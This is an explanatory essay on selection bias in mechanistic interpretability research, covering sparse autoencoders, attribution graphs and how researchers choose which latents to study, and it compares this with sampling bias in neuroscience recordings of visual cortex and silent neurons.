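# Selection effects in which model components interpretability researchers study

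## What is a selection effect, and which parts of a network can it touch?

Interpretability is the study of which properties of its input a neural network represents and how it turns them into an output. The field exists because people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers in the branch called mechanistic interpretability divide a trained network into components, try to work out what each one does, and then try to explain how the components together produce a behaviour.

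A large network has far more components than researchers can examine closely, so they study only some, and those may not be typical. A component is legible if a person can describe its behaviour briefly and accurately. Legible components are easier to notice and write up. If they get most of the attention, findings about components in general may apply only to legible ones. Neuroscientists had a similar worry about single-neuron recording, where active cells and cells with striking responses were overrepresented in the samples.

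### Neurons, layers and activations

A neuron in an artificial network is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons come in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a recursion:

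$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}\big(a^{(l-1)}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f^{(l)}$ is the function layer $l$ computes, and the vectors $a^{(l)}$ are the activations, the last of which is the output. The activations change with the input, while the weights are fixed once training ends.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of activations for each token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons and processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a running sum of the outputs from all layers so far.

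A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Usage varies widely. Joshi and colleagues apply the word to any subspace of the activations, whether or not a person can interpret it, and many papers use it for whatever units their tools produce.

### Why single neurons are often hard to read

The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per feature, and some neurons do behave that way. Barez and colleagues report that researchers in the 2010s inspected the neurons of recurrent language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation.

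Many neurons are polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as firing in response to many unrelated features. Clean and polysemantic neurons often sit side by side in one layer, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The mix varies with depth. The image classifier InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, while in transformer language models the neurons of the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. Researchers looking for neurons to explain therefore find both kinds, and are more likely to succeed with the clean ones.

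The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. This interference is harmful, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the gain from extra features can outweigh the harm, mainly when features are sparse (absent from most inputs).

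Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each either on (1) or off (0), share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder reads a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second. It is wrong only when both features are on, because $h$ is then zero and the decoder reads both as off. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, both are on with probability $p^2$, and the decoder recovers a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance. At $p = 0.01$ that is about 99%. A decoder that can only multiply $h$ by a constant and add another constant recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are.

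Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features can be at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the feature directions do not overlap. With or without superposition, the single neuron is a poor unit of study, so researchers looked for a better one.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

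Most of these researchers settled on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few active units in a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method and applies it to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model from that year.

The encoder comes first. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a much longer list of numbers, one for each unit of the dictionary:

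$$z_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot x + b_i\big)$$

These units are the latents. On any given input nearly all of them are zero, and the few that are not make up the sparse code. The decoder then gives each latent a fixed direction $d_i$ in the original activation space and adds the directions up, each scaled by its latent, plus a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, the directions and the constants so as to make this loss small on average over many activations:

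$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A higher $\lambda$ gives a sparser code but a worse reconstruction. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because an SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, without becoming any sparser.

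This penalty rewards small values as well as zeros, so it pushes the active latents below their proper size. Many newer SAEs penalize the number of active latents instead. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. They start from the loss $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_0$, where $\lVert z(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents, but the released SAEs use a variant that steers this number towards a chosen target.

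Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, but roughly 12 million did. That is too many for people to describe by hand, so a language model usually writes each description from texts on which the latent fires. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent will fire on other texts. The auto-interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the real activations.

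McDougall and colleagues call what an SAE learns a "latent" to distinguish it from a feature, which is something the model represents. The two can differ in odd ways. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined a latent automatically labelled "references to coffee" in the open model Llama 3.1. It fires on the token "coff", including the one in "coffin". When they suppressed the latent and gave the model an unfinished sentence about what five people lowered at a funeral, the model completed it with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

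An SAE describes activations at one place but doesn't show what the network does with them next. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. If researchers freeze the attention patterns, the direct connection between two transcoder latents is linear, so one's influence on the other is much easier to trace.

A circuit is a group of components, and the connections between them, that carries out a task inside the network. The components may be neurons, attention heads or latents. Researchers commonly find a circuit by estimating how much the output would change without each component and keeping the components with large effects.

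### What selection does to a conclusion

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases someone studies differ systematically from the cases they are meant to represent. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* illustrates this with Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net. The net brings up a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If smaller fish slip through the net, the catch is no evidence that the pond has none.

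The *Primer* also describes how the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, wrongly forecast a large win for Alf Landon over Franklin Roosevelt in 1936. The magazine took its survey addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries, but poor voters, who strongly favored Roosevelt, often had neither a telephone nor a car. George Gallup correctly predicted Roosevelt's win with a sample a thousandth the size.

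In a hypothetical dictionary of 1,000 latents, 200 are legible. A researcher studies half of the legible ones and one in twenty of the rest. That makes 100 legible latents and 40 others, so 71% of the latents studied are legible, compared with 20% of the dictionary. Even if all 140 descriptions are accurate, 71% is a badly wrong estimate of the legible share of the whole dictionary.

In general, if a share $s$ of the latents is legible, and the researcher studies a fraction $a$ of the legible ones and a fraction $b$ of the others, the legible share of the sample is

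$$\frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)b}$$

Only the ratio $a/b$ matters here. In the example it is ten, which turns odds of 200 to 800 into 100 to 40. A researcher with twice the budget, who studies all of the legible latents and one in ten of the rest, ends up with 200 legible latents out of 280, again 71%.

Anyone who knows the two rates can correct the error. Dividing 100 by one half gives the original 200, and dividing 40 by one twentieth gives the original 800. But a paper that shows ten good latents without reporting how many were examined doesn't provide the rates. And if the second rate is zero, nothing from the second group appears in the sample, so its original size can't be recovered this way.

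How much harm this does depends on the claim. A single hand-picked latent is enough to show that legible latents exist, but a claim about most latents or the typical latent needs a random sample or known rates. For any other property, such as how strongly latents affect the output, the sample is biased only to the extent that the property correlates with legibility.

### Where selection can enter

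Several steps lie between a trained network and a published finding, and components can drop out at five of them.

1. What the tool can represent. An SAE treats activations at one layer as a sum of a few separate directions. Shi and colleagues describe structure that fits this badly, including features that develop across several layers and activity too dense for a sparse code. Days of the week, to take a contested case, seem to lie on a circle and not along a line. The network may also tilt the field before any tool arrives. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that networks represent easy features more strongly than hard ones, so an analysis that goes by the strength of the signal can miss a feature the computation needs.

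2. Which components researchers search for. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly to save computation and partly because they expected "interesting, abstract features" there. Choosing a task to study is a choice of this kind too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the name "streetlight interpretability" for the practice of picking tasks because they are simple to define and study, and adds that attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well.

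3. Which inputs they use to describe a component. It is common to look at the top-activating examples, the inputs on which the component responds most strongly. Templeton and colleagues print examples from the top 20 for each latent and put a larger random set behind a link. A latent that responds strongly to one thing and weakly to several others looks cleaner at the top than it is. The wrong label that Ronge and colleagues caught could have come from a batch of texts with plenty of coffee in it and no coffins.

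4. Which descriptions they keep. *Scaling Monosemanticity* opens its case with four latents, among them one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper is open about having picked them for their straightforward interpretations, warns that they are not representative, and analyses randomly sampled latents separately. That is good practice, though a reader may well remember the bridge longer than the warning. A minimum auto-interpretability score would filter in much the same way, with less to alert the reader.

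5. Which results get published. Ronge and colleagues complain that presentations of SAE results tend to show the most successful latents and leave the proportion of the others unclear. Cherry-picked results "are not enough to demonstrate the understanding of a neuron", in the words of *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Critics can cherry-pick as well. The failures that Ronge and colleagues display are selected cases, a good many of them about coffee, and they do not reveal what fraction of all labels is wrong.

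Mild preferences compound across these steps. If legible latents are only twice as likely as illegible ones to pass each of the last four steps, the odds of legible to illegible latents rise from 1:4 in the invented dictionary to 16:4 in print, so 80% of the published latents are legible.

Limits on what the tool can represent cause a different problem. A feature that the SAE cannot represent never becomes one of the 1,000 latents, so the "true" share of 20% describes only the dictionary. Sampling latents at random would not recover the missing features. The variance that the SAE fails to explain is a rough measure of what is missing, but it need not reflect how much the missing parts matter.

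Whether interpretability has this kind of bias thus depends partly on whether researchers study legible components more often than others, and whether the ratio is closer to two or to two hundred. It also depends on how much the neglected components do. If they do very little, a skewed sample leads to little more than a wrong percentage, but if they do a good part of the computation, an account based on the legible ones leaves out some of how the model works.

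## What did neuroscience find about which neurons were recorded?

Neurons in the brain signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Until around 2010, most researchers who recorded spikes in a living cortex used a single metal electrode, which could follow one cell or a few at a time. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) describes how the experimenter advanced the electrode slowly through the tissue, looking for spikes, and settled on a cell that fired vigorously. In studies of vision, the experimenter often showed the animal a stimulus while advancing the electrode, typically a bar or a grating drifting across a screen, and stopped when a cell responded to it.

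Experimenters tend to miss several kinds of cell this way. Cells with small spikes are lost in the electrical noise unless the tip is very close. A cell that fires once a minute will probably not fire in the few seconds the tip takes to pass it. A cell that does not respond to bars or gratings may fire often enough, but the experimenter has no reason to stop for it. Levenstein and Okun point out that the need to search at all suggests that most neurons do not fire often. Hundreds of neurons lie within about 50 micrometres of the tip, close enough for it to pick up their spikes, so if most of them fired often, the experimenter would find one wherever the electrode was.

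Researchers had good reasons to select responsive cells. With one electrode and a few hours, they couldn't learn what a cell responds to if it didn't respond to anything they tried. The selection becomes a problem when researchers treat the recorded cells as representative of all the neurons in an area.

### The other 85% of V1

In 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to estimate how much biased sampling had distorted the understanding of the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex that handles signals from the eyes. Researchers had collected data on V1 for forty years and largely agreed on a standard model. In that model, each neuron has a receptive field, a set of weights that it applies to the brightness at each point in the image. It then works much like an artificial neuron, except that the activity of neighbouring neurons also scales its response.

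Olshausen restated the argument the same year in his part of a review by Carandini, Demb and colleagues, *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* He and Field saw five problems, including biased sampling of neurons.

The stimuli were biased too. Experimenters relied on spots, gratings and white noise, which are ideal for characterizing a linear system, but a nonlinear system's responses to simple stimuli don't determine how it will respond to combinations of them. Elsewhere in the review, Jonathan Demb describes a model of one retinal cell that captured 81% of the variance in the cell's response to a new stretch of random flicker. He expected the model's performance to degrade quickly if almost anything about the flicker changed.

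Olshausen and Field thought theories were biased because the emphasis on "telling a story" leads researchers to show where a theory works, and because editors like a tidy picture. They also objected that the standard model treats neurons one by one, even though roughly 60 to 80% of the response variance of a cell in V1's input layer depends on other V1 neurons or on inputs other than those relayed from the eyes through the thalamus. Finally, they complained that the models predict responses to natural scenes badly, a problem they called ecological deviance.

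One of the two numbers in the estimate of how much of V1 was understood is the share of neurons that experimenters had adequately sampled. In his 2004 slides, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen estimates that experimenters missed 5 to 10% of neurons because their spikes were small, 5 to 10% because they were unresponsive, and 50 to 60% because they had low firing rates. These add up to 60 to 80%. Allowing for some overlap, he estimates that 40% were adequately sampled, which he calls generous.

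The large item in that sum is an inference, since nobody had counted the slow cells. Estimates of the brain's energy budget suggest that the average cortical neuron fires only about once a second, yet many studies reported background rates well above that. The slides use an exponential distribution to show how a search could produce the discrepancy. Suppose firing rates follow such a distribution with mean $\mu$, and experimenters overlook every cell that fires more slowly than some threshold $\theta$. The share of cells they catch, and the average rate among those cells, are

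$$\text{share caught} = e^{-\theta/\mu}, \qquad \text{average rate} = \mu + \theta$$

If the cells' mean firing rate is one spike per second and the detection threshold is also one spike per second, the experimenters catch 37% of the cells and measure an average of two spikes per second, twice the true figure. A threshold of only 0.7 to 0.9 spikes per second is enough to miss 50 to 60% of the cells.

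The other number is how well the standard model does on the cells that experimenters did study. Receptive-field models typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance in V1 responses to natural scenes. Olshausen, in *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, multiplies the two on a single slide:

$$0.4 \times (0.3 \text{ to } 0.4) = 0.12 \text{ to } 0.16$$

That leaves about 85% of V1 unexplained.

This figure depends heavily on how unrecorded cells are counted. Let $f$ be the share of cells studied, $v$ the variance the models explain in those cells, and $u$ the variance the same models would explain in all the others. The total is then $fv + (1-f)u$, and the slide sets $u$ to zero. That is a fair way to count what is understood, because nobody can claim to understand cells that nobody has recorded. But if the other cells behaved just like the studied ones, the same models would already explain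 30 to 40% of V1. So a good part of the 85% reflects cells researchers had not checked, rather than activity they had checked and failed to explain.

The variance figure also needs care. Jack Gallant reports in the same review that one receptive-field model predicted about 20% of the total variance in V1 responses during simulated natural vision, and a related model predicted about 40% of the explainable variance. Explainable variance excludes the variation between repeats of the same stimulus, which no model of the stimulus could predict. With the 20% figure, Olshausen's product falls to 8%. For V4, a later visual area, Gallant's preliminary figure was about 10% of the explainable variance, which plainly shows that the models predict poorly there, however the neurons were sampled.

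The reviewers disagreed about how serious the standard model's failures were. Several hoped that a better account of contrast, context and recent history would repair it. Olshausen doubted this because the models missed whole events in a V1 neuron's response and predicted others that did not occur. By contrast, he said, a linear model of the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay station in the thalamus, predicts nearly every event and is mostly wrong only about the size.

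### Recording without the hunt

Eight years later, Köster and Olshausen (2013) tested the sampling argument in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*. They recorded from the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats with silicon probes whose 32 contacts spanned all layers of the cortex at once. They showed natural movies instead of bars and did not seek out cells that responded. They then measured how well a model could predict whether a cell would spike in each 20-millisecond window. The score was the probability that the model ranked a window with a spike above a window without one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

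Köster and Olshausen used a cut-off of 0.6, which they admit is arbitrary, to decide which cells counted as visually responsive. In layer IV, where signals from the eyes arrive, 62% of cells did, compared with 44% in layers II and III, 29% in layer V and 8% in layer VI. Linear models worked best in layers II to IV, and Köster and Olshausen suspect that earlier experimenters had oversampled the upper layers. If they are right, the standard model owes some of its reputation to which layers experimenters recorded from.

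Köster and Olshausen describe their sample as unbiased, but they kept only the 103 cells that fired more than once a second. Most of the cells that Olshausen and Field thought experimenters had missed would fall below that rate, so the study largely leaves the most speculative part of the 2005 argument untested. The cats were also under anaesthesia, and the responsiveness of their cells drifted within minutes, which makes the exact percentages hard to rely on.

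Even the LGN may hold cells that experimenters passed over. In *More than expected*, Sun, Killian and Pezaris (2024) surveyed it in awake monkeys, mostly with multi-contact electrodes that they did not position for the best recording of any one cell. Of 303 units, 75 had no receptive field that they could map. Earlier papers had rarely reported such units. Most of the 75 did respond to the stimulus, but at a lower and steadier rate than the others. The true share may well be higher than a quarter, because Sun and colleagues counted a unit without a receptive field only if it appeared on the same channel as a unit with one, to be sure it was inside the LGN. A model built on receptive fields can look very good in the LGN if the sample leaves out the units without them.

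### How silent are the silent neurons?

In 2006, Shoham, O'Connor and Segev took the argument about quiet cells much further. They compared neurons that fire rarely, or only to very specific stimuli, to astronomy's dark matter, because an electrode would hardly ever detect them. According to Levenstein and Okun, they suggested that more than 90% of cortical neurons might be silent. Interpretability researchers borrowed the phrase "dark matter", but they use it for activity they can measure and cannot explain, rather than for cells missed during recording.

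To check the claim, researchers needed a way to find cells without relying on their spikes. In juxtacellular recording, the experimenter touches a cell with the tip of a glass pipette and detects the cell by this contact. Injecting a small current can then make the cell fire, which confirms that a silent cell is alive and healthy.

Hromádka and colleagues used this method in the auditory cortex of awake rats. Most neurons there fired slowly and a few were very active. The rates were roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. In barrel cortex, the area that processes touch from a rodent's whiskers, O'Connor and colleagues found that only 14 of 106 neurons, about 13%, fired less than once in a hundred seconds. So earlier recordings were biased toward fast-firing cells, but most of the neurons they missed in these areas did fire, at low rates.

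The dentate gyrus is part of the brain's system for spatial memory. Diamantaki, Frey and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration*, made 190 juxtacellular recordings in its granule cell layer while rats explored an arena or a raised track. The cell was silent in 163 of them, or 86%. The real share is probably higher, because the experimenters often discarded a silent cell and moved on to another, even though they were studying silent cells.

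Diamantaki and colleagues also traced the dendrites, the branching fibres that receive input, of seven silent and six active cells. Using only the shape of the dendrites, a simple classifier correctly sorted 11 of the 13 cells, each tested after training on the others. The sample is very small, but if the pattern holds, recording only active granule cells gives a wrong idea of granule cells' anatomy as well as their firing rate.

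The share of silent neurons was 13% in one area and 86% in another, so a single figure for the whole brain would not mean much. Silence also depends on what the animal is doing, since a cell that is quiet in one arena may fire in the next. Saak Ovsepian nevertheless argued that the great majority of neurons in an intact brain are permanently silent. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Silent Neurons*, was unconvinced, and the juxtacellular recordings from cortex give little support to such a strong claim.

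### Two instruments, two pictures of one cortex

Two-photon calcium imaging seemed to avoid the problem entirely. Researchers breed mice whose neurons make a protein that glows when it binds calcium. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so a microscope can film the activity of hundreds of neurons at once. Neurons that never fire are also visible, provided they make the protein.

Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) compared two-photon imaging with modern electrodes in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*. The Allen Institute had shown the same gratings, photographs and film clips to two sets of awake mice on closely matched equipment. Its researchers imaged neurons in one set and recorded from the other with Neuropixels, silicon probes with many contacts along their length. Siegle and colleagues restricted both datasets to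 likely excitatory neurons in five visual areas, which left 41,578 imaged neurons from 170 mice and 11,030 electrically recorded neurons from 52 mice.

They measured whether each neuron responded, which stimulus it preferred and how selective it was. A neuron counted as responsive if it reacted significantly on at least a quarter of the trials with its best stimulus, and they took that stimulus as its preference. Their main measure of selectivity runs from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every stimulus, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one.

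The electrodes showed a larger share of responsive neurons than imaging did in every area and for every type of stimulus, while imaging showed sharper selectivity. A researcher with only one of the datasets would therefore reach different conclusions about how many neurons respond and how selective they are, depending on the method, but would find about the same mix of preferred orientations, directions and speeds of flicker.

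Siegle and colleagues tested the possible causes. The probes had recorded more cells in layer 5 and the microscope more in layer 4, but matching the samples by layer changed the results very little. Matching the mice by how much they ran made hardly any difference either. To check whether the glowing protein had altered the neurons, the team made electrode recordings in mice that carried it. The neurons in these mice were no less responsive than those in ordinary mice, and about as selective.

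Most of the gap in selectivity came from the calcium signal itself. Four spikes in a rapid burst produce a far brighter flash than four spikes spread over two seconds, so imaging exaggerates bursts and tends to miss single spikes. Siegle and colleagues converted the electrode data into simulated calcium signals and analysed them in the same way as the real ones. The distance between the two sets of selectivity scores fell from 0.41 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Selectivity also depended on the algorithm used to extract events from the fluorescence. One imaged neuron had an orientation selectivity of 0.91 with one algorithm and 0.45 with another.

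The conversion did not reduce the gap in responsiveness, and sampling bias was again a factor. From the number of excitatory cells each probe detected, the team estimated a density of 42,000 per cubic millimetre, compared with a known density of about 90,000 in mouse visual cortex. The probes were therefore missing more than half of the cells or merging them with their neighbours. A program needs enough spikes from a cell to learn their shape, so it misses the quietest cells first. The two methods agreed on responsiveness only after the team applied the simulated conversion and restricted the comparison to neurons that were active enough and had little contamination from other neurons' spikes.

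What counts as a cell also depends on the spike-sorting software. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (de Vries, Siegle and colleagues, 2023) describes how an outside group ran six spike-sorting programs on one of these electrode recordings. More than a thousand units appeared in only one program's output, and just 73 appeared in the output of five or more.

So electrodes kept a milder form of the old bias. Imaging largely avoids that bias, but it changed what each neuron seemed to be doing. Siegle and colleagues had no ground truth for either dataset and do not say which method is better. Where the two methods agree, neither bias is likely to have produced the result, which is a good reason to trust the findings on preference.

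### The cells that fit the textbook

In 2020, researchers reported on the institute's imaging data from nearly 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. About nine in ten did not fit the standard picture, according to Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought*. Researchers already knew that such variable, less specific neurons existed, but had not expected them to be the majority.

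Saskia de Vries, who led the work with two colleagues, said, "It's not that the previous studies were all a big mistake". According to her, the cells those studies described are real but turn out to be a very small fraction of the cortex. De Vries and colleagues later pointed out that much of the foundational work had used stimuli that experimenters tuned by hand to each neuron. Although this method is good for learning about a single neuron, it is a poor way to learn how common that kind of neuron is.

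The nine-in-ten figure is an imprecise measure of the old bias. The survey used calcium imaging, which shows fewer responsive neurons than electrodes do. A survey with electrodes might well have found a larger share of cells that fit, partly because it would have missed quiet ones. Much of the classic work was also on cats and monkeys, and mice may differ. But only a large correction would make the textbook cell typical. The survey did not contradict the older claim that cells with tidy receptive fields exist, and the comparison by Siegle and colleagues suggests that measurements of what neurons prefer are fairly robust.

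### Do the quiet cells do anything?

A biased sample matters less if the neurons outside it are idle. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited* (Gauld, Packer and colleagues, 2024) examined this in mouse barrel cortex. The researchers trained mice to lick to one side to report whether their left or right whiskers moved more, and imaged neurons in the upper layers while the mice did a version of the task. On average, 14% of the neurons preferred movement on the opposite side of the body and 14% preferred the same side. The other 72%, which the researchers called non-coding, had no significant preference and no reliable response.

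They then used light to activate chosen neurons during trials in which the mouse could barely tell the two sides apart. They targeted 30 neurons at a time and activated about 19. This biased the mice's judgements, and the bias grew with the number of neurons activated. Non-coding neurons accounted for most of the effect.

A researcher who had studied only the neurons with a clear preference would have missed the ones that produced most of this effect. But "non-coding" describes how these neurons behaved in one task, and Gauld and colleagues acknowledge that they may code for something the task did not vary. The stimulation was also artificial, because it made the non-coding neurons fire when they would usually be quiet. During normal sensory processing, inhibition from the surrounding network suppressed them more strongly than the other neurons. The experiment shows that non-coding neurons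 can influence a decision, but testing whether a mouse normally needs them would require silencing them and seeing whether its judgement got worse.

Some neurons that seem unresponsive may still contribute to a task. NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, reported experiments in rodents in which the cells that looked least active during a task may have been the most important for doing it correctly. Such cells could contribute through the timing of their spikes. Levenstein and Okun cite recordings from auditory cortex in which a stimulus changed the intervals between a neuron's spikes without an apparent change in its firing rate. An experimenter who only counted spikes would classify that neuron as unresponsive.

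### What carries over to artificial networks

A researcher with access to a model can read every activation in every layer, on any input, without having to search for neurons. Units that never fire show up as rows of zeros, which let Templeton and colleagues count the latents that never fired in their sample. Because the number of units is known exactly, anyone who samples them can calculate the sampling rates. The same input also gives essentially the same activations every time, so the gap between total and explainable variance that complicates studies of V1 nearly disappears. If an account of a network's activations leaves 30% of their variance unexplained, that 30% can't be attributed to noise in the network.

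Interpretability researchers lack a check that neuroscientists have. Spike sorters and SAEs both divide a mixed signal into units according to built-in assumptions, but a spike sorter's units are meant to be cells, which anatomists can count independently. Siegle and colleagues could tell that their probes were missing more than half of the neurons because they had a figure of 90,000 neurons per cubic millimetre for comparison. Nobody has an independent count of the features in a language model, so researchers can't tell in the same way when an SAE misses half of them.

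Several of Olshausen and Field's other complaints don't depend on electrodes and apply to interpretability too. Gratings suited the linear models that physiologists already had, and interpretability researchers can likewise choose texts and tasks that suit their tools. The pressure to tell a tidy story is at least as strong in interpretability, where researchers publish pictures of their best latents. The remedies also apply, and some are easier to carry out in neural networks. Researchers can run two different tools on the same network and keep the findings on which they agree, which takes computing time but no animal experiments. They can silence the neglected units with a few lines of code, whereas the equivalent experiment is still missing in barrel cortex.

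The explanation for the bias in neuroscience does not carry over to interpretability. Physiologists missed quiet neurons because their instrument could not find them, whereas interpretability researchers have access to all the activations but far too little time to look at each. If legible components are over-represented in their work, the cause must be how tools divide the activations into units, or what people choose to examine, describe and publish.

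## How do interpretability researchers choose what to study?

Interpretability researchers often report how they picked a layer, a latent or a prompt. Anthropic has given the fullest accounts, publishing long case studies and being fairly open about how it arrived at them. Groups that say less about their choices may be just as selective.

### Finding one latent among millions

In their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs only on the residual stream at the middle layer, which limited what they could study before they had a dictionary of latents to choose from. Using the residual stream should make it easier to capture features that the network spreads over several layers, and they hoped the middle layer would contain abstract features. But on some prompts, the latents that most affected the answer mainly described the input or output, not interesting intermediate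 steps. They suspected that the relevant computation took place in earlier or later layers, where they had no SAE.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* searched its finished dictionaries in four ways, mainly by writing a prompt about a concept and checking which latents fired most strongly on a particular token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five included the Golden Gate Bridge latent, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

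The strongest latents often related to punctuation or syntax rather than the concept. To remove these, the researchers used several prompts on the same topic and kept only the latents that fired on all of them. They also added negative prompts, which lacked the concept, and threw out any latent that fired on those. When they searched with a picture of the bridge, the negative prompt was a picture of Taylor Swift.

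The researchers also looked for latents to study among geometric neighbours, the latents whose directions lie close to that of a latent already known to be interesting. The neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge latent included latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco.

The last way was attribution, which estimates how much a latent pushes the model towards one next word and away from another. If $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ are the model's scores for the two words, the attribution of latent $i$ is

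$$A_i = z_i \; d_i \cdot \nabla_x(\ell_a - \ell_b)$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's activation, $d_i$ is its direction, and the gradient gives the effect on the score difference of a small change in the activations $x$.

Ranking latents by attribution and ranking them by activation strength can give very different results. Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off each active latent in turn to measure its effect on the answer. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest effect, compared with only three of the ten that fired most strongly. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was among the five most important but ranked 70th by activation strength. The researchers call this a "somewhat cherry-picked example", so the size of the gap may not be typical.

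Searching by prompt or by neighbour starts from a concept someone already has in mind, so it is unlikely to find a latent for something nobody thought of. Attribution can find latents on any subject, as long as they matter to the answer. All four searches relied on automatically written labels, which the researchers say made the searches much more effective. A latent with a vague or muddled label is therefore easy to overlook even when a search returns it.

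Templeton and colleagues also required the four latents that open their paper to have straightforward interpretations, because this made the automatic scoring more reliable. For their claim about latents in general, they compared 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen neurons and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average. This comparison avoids the search bias, but it covers only one dictionary at one layer.

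### Choosing a prompt and simplifying its graph

The same company then turned from single latents to circuits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million latents. For each prompt they computed an attribution graph, a map of how the active latents influence each other and the output. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed latents for Dallas activating latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to produce "Austin".

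Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from these successes, and they call them "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools".

The one-quarter success rate is a rough estimate that depends on what the researchers considered satisfying and which prompts they chose to try. If they favoured prompts where they expected a clean mechanism, the rate for ordinary user requests would be lower, and if they sought out difficult behaviour, it might be higher. Still, few papers report any such rate. This one implies about three failures for every success, which readers could not have learned from the published successes alone.

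The best-known case in the paper is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" become active before the model starts the second line, which it then ends with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found such latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder has no latents for some planned words, in which case planning is more common than the graphs suggest, or the model does not always plan, in which case the couplet illustrates only one of the ways the model writes verse.

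After the choice of prompt, each step from the graph to the published diagram removes material:

- The prompt itself excludes every latent that is not active on it. A mechanism that the model uses only in long conversations will never appear in the graph of a one-line question.
- Pruning deletes the latents and connections that contribute little to the output. Many small contributions could add up to a large one, but a reader of the pruned graph will not see them.
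- Grouping by hand merges latents with related meanings into "supernodes". One of the latents in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. In the diagram it is simply part of "Texas", and Lindsey and colleagues point out that the legal side of its meaning may matter on other prompts.

The researchers also left out much of what they call "boring" circuitry. In a graph for an addition problem, many latents indicate only that the text is about numbers, or make the model more likely to output some number. According to Lindsey and colleagues, such latents are essential to the model's function but don't explain how it arrives at the specific number. A large fraction of the active latents on a typical prompt are boring in this sense. The diagrams therefore mostly show what made an output different from similar ones, rather than everything the model did to produce it.

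Some of the researchers' habits limit the bias. They settled the labels and groupings before testing them by suppressing latents in the real model, and they tried to run these tests only after choosing a case. They therefore chose cases because the graphs made sense, rather than because the cases had passed the tests.

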